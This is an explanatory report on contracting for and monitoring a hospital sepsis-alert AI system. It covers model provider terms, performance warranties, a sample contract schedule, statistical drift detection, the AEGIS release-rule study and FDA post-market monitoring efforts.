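Suppose the sepsis supplier adds a feature that uses another company's general model to summarise each patient's notes. The hospital has a contract with the supplier, but the supplier's own protection depends on the model provider's terms.

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic provides the service and its outputs "as is" and disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate or complete. With some exceptions, the terms limit liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. They indemnify customers only against intellectual property claims. Anthropic may end the agreement on 30 days' notice and accepts no liability for losses from a suspension.

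In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI warrants that the service will match its documentation in all material respects, but not that its content will be accurate. The agreement has a similar 12-month cap. If an update materially reduces functionality, OpenAI notifies the customer, who has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement. The sepsis supplier could not run a proper clinical test in that time. The customer must also indemnify OpenAI against claims related to applications the customer builds. If a patient sued OpenAI over a wrong summary, the sepsis supplier might have to cover OpenAI's costs as well as its own.

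These are standard terms, and a large customer may negotiate others. Otherwise, a supplier that promises accurate summaries takes on a risk it can't pass back to the model provider. If the supplier pays the provider $50,000 a year and owes a hospital $500,000, it could recover at most a tenth of that, and probably less, because both agreements generally exclude indirect losses.

When a provider retires the underlying model, the supplier has to move to a replacement, test it and perhaps make a new regulatory submission. Thirty days may not be enough for the testing alone. The supplier also can't roll back to a version that the provider no longer runs. Dawson suggests asking how long a provider will maintain a fixed version, but doubts that even the biggest customers have much room to negotiate.

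The hospital can ask the supplier to name the underlying model and version, pass on any notice within two working days, and test a possible replacement before it needs one. The summary feature should be separate from the alert, so the hospital can switch off the summaries without losing the sepsis scores. A supplier that needs more certainty can run a model on its own servers, where no outside company can retire it.

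### The argument over accuracy warranties

Suppliers argue that ordinary software warranties don't suit AI. The output can vary in ways nobody can fully predict, and the customer influences it. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) gives an example from outside health care in which a supplier resists liability because the customer provided flawed data. The sepsis supplier could also blame late laboratory results, missing temperatures and an alert threshold the hospital chose. It might also have to raise its price for every hospital to cover the risk of a few large claims.

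In the same article, the buyer replies that the supplier chose the model and is best placed to test it. A supplier can also promise an average result even when individual outputs are unpredictable. Nobody can promise that the alert will flag a particular patient, but a supplier with good test data can estimate how many of 600 it will flag. The contract can state conditions that exclude failures in the hospital's own systems, and comparing a release with the original version can show whether worse results come from the release or from a change in the patients.

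The supplier is right to refuse a warranty that every score will be correct. Its case for refusing to guarantee a minimum measured performance over a quarter is much weaker, if the conditions are fair and the minimum allows for chance variation. A supplier that won't guarantee such a minimum should explain how it can advertise a sensitivity figure. Mack suggests tiered warranties or insurance-backed protection as compromises. For example, a hospital could accept a lower minimum for the first two quarters while the supplier learns how the alert performs on the hospital's patients.

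### A sample schedule for the sepsis alert

All figures in this schedule are invented, and the hospital's lawyers would need to adapt it to local law.

| Term | Agreed wording |
|---|---|
| Patients and conditions | All adult inpatients. A patient with no score counts as missed, unless the hospital's own systems failed for more than two hours. This exception may remove at most 5% of sepsis cases. |
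| Sensitivity | At least 75% each quarter, and no more than three points below the original version on the same patients. |
| Specificity | At least 88% each quarter. |
| Calculation | The hospital calculates the measured figures from its records and the alert's logs, using the sepsis definition in the annex. |
| Disputes | The supplier may object within ten working days. A named independent clinician decides disputed cases within 20 more. |
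| Early action | If the alert flags fewer than 150 of the first 200 sepsis cases after a release, the supplier restores the earlier version within four hours of the hospital's report. |
| Credits | $12,000 for a quarter below either sensitivity floor. Below the specificity floor, $15 for each false alert beyond 10% of patients without sepsis. Credits don't limit other claims. |
| Correction | The supplier restores the promised performance within 30 days, at its own cost. |
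| Updates | 45 days' notice with version, reasons and test results. The hospital may test, delay or refuse any release. Urgent safety fixes need 24 hours' notice. |
| Old versions | Full support and security fixes for 12 months after replacement. The 75% sensitivity and 88% specificity floors continue to apply. |
| Logs and audit | Logs within two working days of a request. One audit a year, plus one after any missed quarter. |
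| Incidents | Each party reports a serious fault within 24 hours, including faults at other hospitals using the same version. |
| Hospital data | The supplier may use de-identified records only to retrain and test this alert. |
| Outside models | The supplier names any outside model and passes on notices of change or retirement within two working days. |
| Suspension | The hospital may suspend the alert at any time. It pays no fee while a fault caused by the supplier continues. |
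| Termination and exit | The hospital may leave after two missed quarters in any four, or if a fault remains after 30 days. The supplier then provides up to six months' service at the same price and returns all logs and settings. |
| Liability and insurance | The supplier covers patient claims to the extent that its model, updates or missing warnings caused the harm, up to $5 million. It keeps insurance for that amount until three years after the contract ends. |

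## Checking the guarantee in use

Under the sample schedule, the hospital calculates the sepsis alert's sensitivity every quarter. To do this, it needs a record of what the alert did, a reliable count of the patients who had sepsis, and a statistical test that can distinguish a real decline from chance.

### The monitoring routine

The hospital repeats five steps, most of them monthly:

1. Log every score with its inputs, time, threshold and model version, and record what staff did next.
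2. Find out which patients had sepsis.
3. Calculate the agreed measures and test whether they have changed.
4. Find the cause of any change.
5. Respond in a way the hospital and supplier agreed beforehand.

*Evaluation and Monitoring* divides the measures into technical ones such as calibration, operational ones such as override rates, and patient outcomes such as deaths from sepsis. It calls tracking only the technical measures the most common failure in practice. The book gives no data for that claim, but it is plausible, because a model's sensitivity can hold steady while nurses stop reading its alerts. Ardic and Dinc recommend a small set of measures, each linked to a predefined action. For the sepsis alert, the set could look like this, with invented limits:

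| Measure | Checked | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions with no score | Daily | More than 2% | IT checks the data feeds the same day |
| Number of alerts | Weekly | 25% above or below normal | Compare each input with last month's values |
| True alerts that staff override | Monthly | More than 15% | Talk to staff and read the records |
| Sensitivity | Monthly | Control chart signals a fall | Review missed cases and rerun the original version |
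| Sensitivity by patient group | Quarterly | 10 points below the overall figure | Read the group's missed cases |

The hospital should keep the same definition of sepsis throughout the contract. Dutta and colleagues found more than twice as many cases under one official definition as under another, so switching definitions could be mistaken for a change in the model.

### Late and missing outcomes

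A patient admitted on 30 March may develop sepsis on 8 April and go home on 20 April, and reviewers may settle the diagnosis in May. If the hospital calculates March's sensitivity on 1 April, it includes only the cases that developed quickly, which may be easier or harder to detect than the rest. It is better to calculate it a fixed time after the month ends, such as 45 days, and rely on input checks and alert counts until then.

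Some outcomes never reach the hospital's records. A patient may move to another hospital before the diagnosis, or staff may treat an infection without recording sepsis. These gaps favour the supplier if reviewers look harder at flagged patients. Suppose reviewers find all 160 sepsis cases that the alert flagged but only 20 of the 40 it missed. Measured sensitivity is then 160 of 180, or 89%, when the true figure is 80%.

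Reviewers will find more of the missed sepsis cases by reading the records of every unflagged patient who received antibiotics, had a blood culture or moved to intensive care than by sampling unflagged patients at random. Only 40 of the 3,460 unflagged patients have sepsis, so a random sample of 300 would contain about three or four of them. A small random sample of the remaining patients should supplement the targeted review.

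### Outcomes that the alert has changed

The alert also affects the outcomes used to judge it. In the earlier example, early treatment stopped 40 of the 160 correctly flagged patients from meeting the definition of sepsis. That leaves 160 recorded sepsis cases, of which 120 were flagged, a sensitivity of 75%. If staff respond better and prevent 60 cases, measured sensitivity falls to 100 of 140, or 71%, and the supplier appears to have broken its promise because more patients avoided sepsis.

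Measured sensitivity can also be too high. Some definitions of sepsis require a blood culture and antibiotics, and an alert prompts doctors to order both. If 20 flagged patients without sepsis meet the definition for this reason, measured sensitivity rises from 80% to 82%. The two errors can partly cancel out, so a steady measured sensitivity doesn't show that either error is small.

| Remedy | What it needs | Main weakness |
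|---|---|---|
| Expert review of patients treated early | Reviewers who can't see the score | Reviewers have to judge what would have happened |
| Counting only scores from before clinicians acted | Accurate times for orders | Doesn't restore the cases that treatment prevented |
| Causal weighting | Similar patients who were not treated early | Fails if doctors had unrecorded reasons |
| Comparison around the alert threshold | Many patients with scores close to it | Covers only those patients |
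| Withholding some alerts at random | Ethics approval | Some patients lose a useful warning |

Causal weighting uses patients who were not treated early to estimate what would have happened to those who were. Each untreated patient gets a weight of

1 / (1 − probability of early treatment).

Suppose 100 flagged patients have similar readings and doctors treat 80 of them early. The probability of not being treated early is 0.2, so each of the other 20 gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. If 16 of those 20 develop sepsis, an estimated 80 of the 100 (16 × 5) would have developed it without early treatment.

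This estimate is reliable only if the records include the reasons doctors left patients untreated. If doctors left the 20 untreated because those patients looked well, and nobody recorded that, the true number is higher than 80. If doctors treat every flagged patient, there are no untreated patients to weight, so this method can't produce an estimate. Even when neither problem arises, an estimate based on 20 patients is uncertain by about 17.5 percentage points.

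Comparing patients just below the alert threshold with those at or just above it avoids some of these problems. If the alert sounds at a score of 60, patients who score 59 don't get one, but their risk is nearly the same as that of patients who score 60, so a difference in outcomes is probably due to the alert. The comparison doesn't require withholding alerts from anyone, but it provides little evidence about patients who score 90, for whom the alert matters most.

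Withholding alerts at random gives the clearest answer about whether they help. If the hospital hid 5% of its alerts, it would hide 27 a month, including eight for patients with sepsis, or 96 a year. If nurses found three in four of those 96 patients unaided, about 24 would go undetected. This is hard to justify just to check a contract. It is easier to defend when clinicians don't know whether the alert helps, and an ethics committee has approved the study, excluded patients with the highest scores and set a rule for stopping early. Introducing the alert ward by ward, in random order, allows a similar comparison, and every ward eventually gets the alert.

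Expert review is probably the best choice for routine monitoring. Reviewers can label each patient "sepsis", "no sepsis" or "probably prevented", and the hospital can calculate sensitivity with and without the third group. If the alert reaches the guaranteed minimum sensitivity only when that group is included, the contract needs to state whether to include it.

### How many cases the hospital needs

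With 200 sepsis cases, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a 95% interval of about ±5.5 points. With only 20 cases, the interval is about ±17.5 points. In a patient group with 20 cases a month, measured sensitivity could therefore be 65% one month and 90% the next with no real change in the system's performance.

To detect a fall in sensitivity from p₀ to p₁, the hospital needs n sepsis cases, where n is about

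n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

The value 1.645 gives a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

| Fall in sensitivity | Sepsis cases needed | Whole hospital, 200 a month | Patient group, 20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 110 | Under 3 weeks | 5–6 months |
| 80% to 75% | 420 | About 2 months | 21 months |
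| 80% to 77% | 1,140 | Nearly 6 months | Nearly 5 years |

A supplier that retrains quarterly makes seven releases in 21 months, so the group's 420 cases would come from several versions. A small hospital with ten sepsis cases a month would need 42 months to detect the five-point fall, which is longer than a three-year contract. Both the group and the small hospital need pooled data from other hospitals running the same version.

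Specificity is much easier to monitor, because the hospital has 3,800 patients a month without sepsis. Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% takes about 1,470 of these patients, or less than two weeks' admissions. A hospital will therefore usually notice extra false alarms well before it can confirm extra missed cases.

### Control charts and sequential tests

The calculation above is for a single test planned in advance. A hospital that runs the same test every month will get more false alarms, as with repeated tests of updates. Control charts and sequential tests are designed for results that keep arriving.

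The simplest control chart plots each month's sensitivity against fixed limits, usually three standard errors either side of the expected value. With 200 cases a month and an expected sensitivity of 80%, the standard error is 2.8 points, so the limits are about 71.5% and 88.5%. If sensitivity stays at 80%, a month will fall below the lower limit by chance only about once in 400 months. But if sensitivity drops to 75%, the chart has about a one in seven chance of signalling each month, so it takes about seven months on average to detect the drop.

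A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is quicker because it adds up small shortfalls. The hospital picks a value halfway between acceptable and unacceptable performance, here 77.5%. Each month it adds the shortfall below that value to a running total, subtracts any excess, and never lets the total go below zero. Suppose the chart signals when the total passes 7:

| Month | Measured sensitivity | Change in total | Running total |
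|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 76% | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 74% | +3.5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 75% | +2.5 | 7.5, signal |

None of these months would fall outside the simpler chart's limits. With a limit of 7, the CUSUM gives false alarms roughly as often as the simpler chart but detects a fall to 75% in about three and a half months on average.

A sequential test updates the evidence after every case. One such test, the sequential probability ratio test, compares two possible sensitivities, such as 80% and 75%. Each missed case adds ln(0.25/0.20), or 0.223, to a score, and each flagged case adds ln(0.75/0.80), or −0.065. The hospital concludes that sensitivity has fallen if the score reaches 2.77, and that it has held if the score reaches −1.56. These limits correspond to the same error rates as before. On average, the test needs about 260 cases if sensitivity is 75% and 190 if it is 80%,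 compared with 420 for the fixed test, though an individual run can take longer.

This test suits a question with a clear starting point, such as whether the version released on 1 April is worse than promised. The CUSUM is better for drift, which can begin at any time. Both methods depend on reviewers, because neither can include a case until a reviewer has decided whether the patient had sepsis.

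The insulin controller receives glucose readings every few minutes, so its maker can see outcomes quickly. The maker can chart each wearer's weekly time in the target range against that person's earlier results. The maker should also chart the learned settings and the total insulin delivered, which can rise while glucose stays normal.

### Finding the cause

When a chart signals, the hospital should start with the causes that are quickest to check: first missing scores, then changed inputs, then changes in how staff record or count sepsis. *Evaluation and Monitoring* notes that faults in the data supply are the easiest kind of drift to fix but easy to miss, because from outside they don't look like a failure of the model. If the data are sound, the hospital should then rerun the original version on the same patients, as in the disputed month.

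Nurses may already know the cause. If their ward has started sending blood samples to a different laboratory, they can explain in one conversation what would take an analyst days to find. The hospital should know the cause before the supplier retrains the model, because retraining on faulty values builds the fault into the model.

### AEGIS and its release decisions

AEGIS, the software that Afdideh and colleagues tested on sepsis records, turns part of this routine into fixed rules. After each retraining, one set of rules determines whether the hospital may use the new version. A separate alarm applies to the version already in use, so the two results can differ.

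The software checks the release rules in this order and stops at the first one that applies:

| Decision | Main rule in the sepsis test |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 65% on the fixed test patients |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 66%, or more than 1.5 points below the first version's 72.3% |
| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | Drift score from 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Approve | None of the above |

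The drift score is the share of 34 monitored inputs whose values differ significantly from the reference data. The alarm sounds if this score exceeds 0.90, if the version in use performs below a minimum on the newest patients, or if it performs much worse on them than it did on the fixed test patients.

The researchers ran 11 assessments:

| Assessment | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Decision | Alarm |
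|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First model | 72.3% | 93.3% | 0 | Approve | No |
| 1–5 | Same hospital | 74.2–75.3% | 92.6–93.2% | 0 | Approve, all five | No |
| 6 | Another hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | 0.41 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Clean batch, but contaminated training data | 70.2% | 95.0% | 0 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 69.7% | 95.6% | 1.00 | Approve | Yes |
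| 9 | Clean batch | 82.4% | 85.6% | 0.03 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | 99.9% | 1.00 | Reject | Yes |

In assessment 8, the software approved the new version while raising an alarm about the old one. Afdideh and colleagues argue that this makes sense, because a failing model in use is a reason to release an acceptable replacement sooner. However, the software tested the new version on the fixed test patients and the old one on the 100 extreme records, so the approval doesn't show that the new version would perform any better on the extreme values. If a laboratory feed had started using the wrong unit, for example, replacing the model might not help.

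The approval is also odd because the new version's sensitivity was 2.6 points below the first version's, a larger loss than the 2.1 points that sent assessment 7 to clinical review. The researchers' comparison of simpler rule sets confirms that assessment 8 would have gone to clinical review without an extra rule that defers this check. A hospital using such a system should ask for the clinical reason behind any rule that allows approval despite a larger loss.

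In Assessment 9, a different gap let the new version get full approval even though its specificity was 7.7 percentage points below the first version's. At the invented hospital, that drop would mean about 290 more false alarms a month. The new version was compared with the first only on sensitivity, and the separate minimum for specificity was far below the first version's level.

The last assessment is the most serious because no new version is acceptable and the old one may be failing. A hospital in that position needs to use its manual procedure or an earlier version, and to keep the corrupted records out of the next training run. In the sepsis test, the software added every batch to the training data regardless of the decision, which would be unsafe on a real ward.

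Without the extra rules, the system would have rejected only versions below the 65% floor, and so would have caught only assessment 10. The decisions were fairly stable when the researchers repeatedly resampled the test patients, except in assessment 7, where only 59% of the samples gave the same result. That was a borderline case, so sending it to clinicians was reasonable.

The researchers also tested AEGIS on software that outlines brain tumours in scans, using only approval, rejection and the alarm. Each new version had to match the score of the last approved one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect outline. AEGIS approved updates 3 to 7 and rejected all five that followed, starting with one that scored 0.723 against the last approved version's 0.742. If the rules had allowed a drop of slightly more than 0.019, all five, nearly half of the updates, would have passed.

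### What the drift score can detect

The test on real records from two hospitals is the best evidence that the drift score works, because the researchers didn't create the difference between the hospitals. They drew 100 batches of each size from each hospital. AUROC here measures how well the score separated the two hospitals' batches.

| Patients in batch | AUROC | Average score, other hospital | Other-hospital batches flagged at 0.30 |
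|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 100% |

No batch from the original hospital triggered a false alarm at the 0.30 threshold. But the average score rises with batch size even though the difference between the hospitals is the same, because larger samples make smaller differences statistically significant. With 100 patients, the score separated the hospitals perfectly but never reached 0.30. A threshold set for each batch size would detect the change sooner. This matters most for small hospitals, since one with 200 admissions a month would take two and a half months to fill a batch of 500.

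Even the batches of 1,000 never reached the alarm level of 0.90. Because every input counts equally, at least 11 of the 34 inputs must change before the score reaches 0.30. A new analyser that altered only the lactate results would affect a few inputs at most, so the hospital should also monitor its most important inputs separately.

Afdideh and colleagues present AEGIS as a proof of concept. All its thresholds are illustrative, and a real maker would have to derive its own from a formal risk analysis. The researchers designed assessments 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions, so the results show that the rules work as written but not how often they would catch real failures. The sepsis model also used data from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, which a live alert wouldn't have. The drift score covers only the inputs.

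### Adverse-event reports

A regulator is unlikely to notice a failing product from reports of harm. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) shows why in its review of the 943 reports on AI devices mentioned earlier. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. They aren't necessarily the most dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used each device, and their makers may have been more diligent about reporting.

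None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with about 22% for medical devices in general. The reports described both deaths as unrelated to the device. One injury report concerned a heart scan wrongly read as negative, an error the maker traced to a human analyst.

Better forms would not solve the main problem, which is that some faults show up only across many cases. A maker must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. That isn't a malfunction, because one in five patients with that prediction should be healthy. If the device gives 100 patients an 80% risk and only 30 have the disease, it is overestimating risk, but no single case shows this.

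Similarly, if the sepsis alert's sensitivity falls from 80% to 75%, it misses 50 patients a month instead of 40. Doctors can't tell which ten of the 50 it would have caught before, so nobody has an event to report. Clinicians who find a tool useless may also ignore it without reporting it.

Low numbers of adverse event reports and recalls are weak evidence of safety. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled, lower rates than for other devices cleared by the same route. The lower rates could mean that AI devices are safer, or that the reporting system misses their typical failures.

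Babic and colleagues suggest that makers send the FDA quarterly updates on significant changes in training data and conditions of use, and check whether similar patients get similar results. This would help less with a change at one hospital that the maker hasn't noticed than with changes the maker knows about, so the hospital still needs its own monitoring.

### Hospital results and the FDA's request for comment

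The 2026 studies of the Epic sepsis model, described earlier, show some of what hospitals can learn from their own records. They found large differences between sites, age groups and ways of counting alerts. But their main results are single figures for a study period, whereas a hospital checking a guarantee needs to repeat the calculation for each release.

The FDA has acknowledged that it needs better evidence on monitoring. On 30 September 2025, it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). *Request For Public Comment* (FDA, 2025) notes that many devices are tested mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices behave in changing conditions. The agency asked which measures people use, where the data come from, what should trigger a closer investigation, and how to respond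 when performance declines. It was most interested in methods already used at scale in clinical settings. The request closed on 1 December 2025 and set no rules.

Lenz reports that the FDA, in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to make this kind of trade in practice. The monitoring options include repeating benchmark tests at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and checking for declining performance. Some of these may need new legal powers. Makers may also have to monitor the foundation model their product is built on, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

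The trade would be reasonable for a product used at large hospitals that can detect a decline within weeks, but riskier at a hospital that needs 42 months to detect a five-point fall, unless the maker pools results from all its customers. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper has drawn more than 500 comments with competing advice.

Finished guidance may come sooner for other AI devices. In October 2026 the FDA made it a priority for the next 12 months to finish its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It also plans to draft guidance on generative AI in that period. A hospital signing a contract now can't wait for either document, so it should write its own measures, checking dates and limits into the contract.
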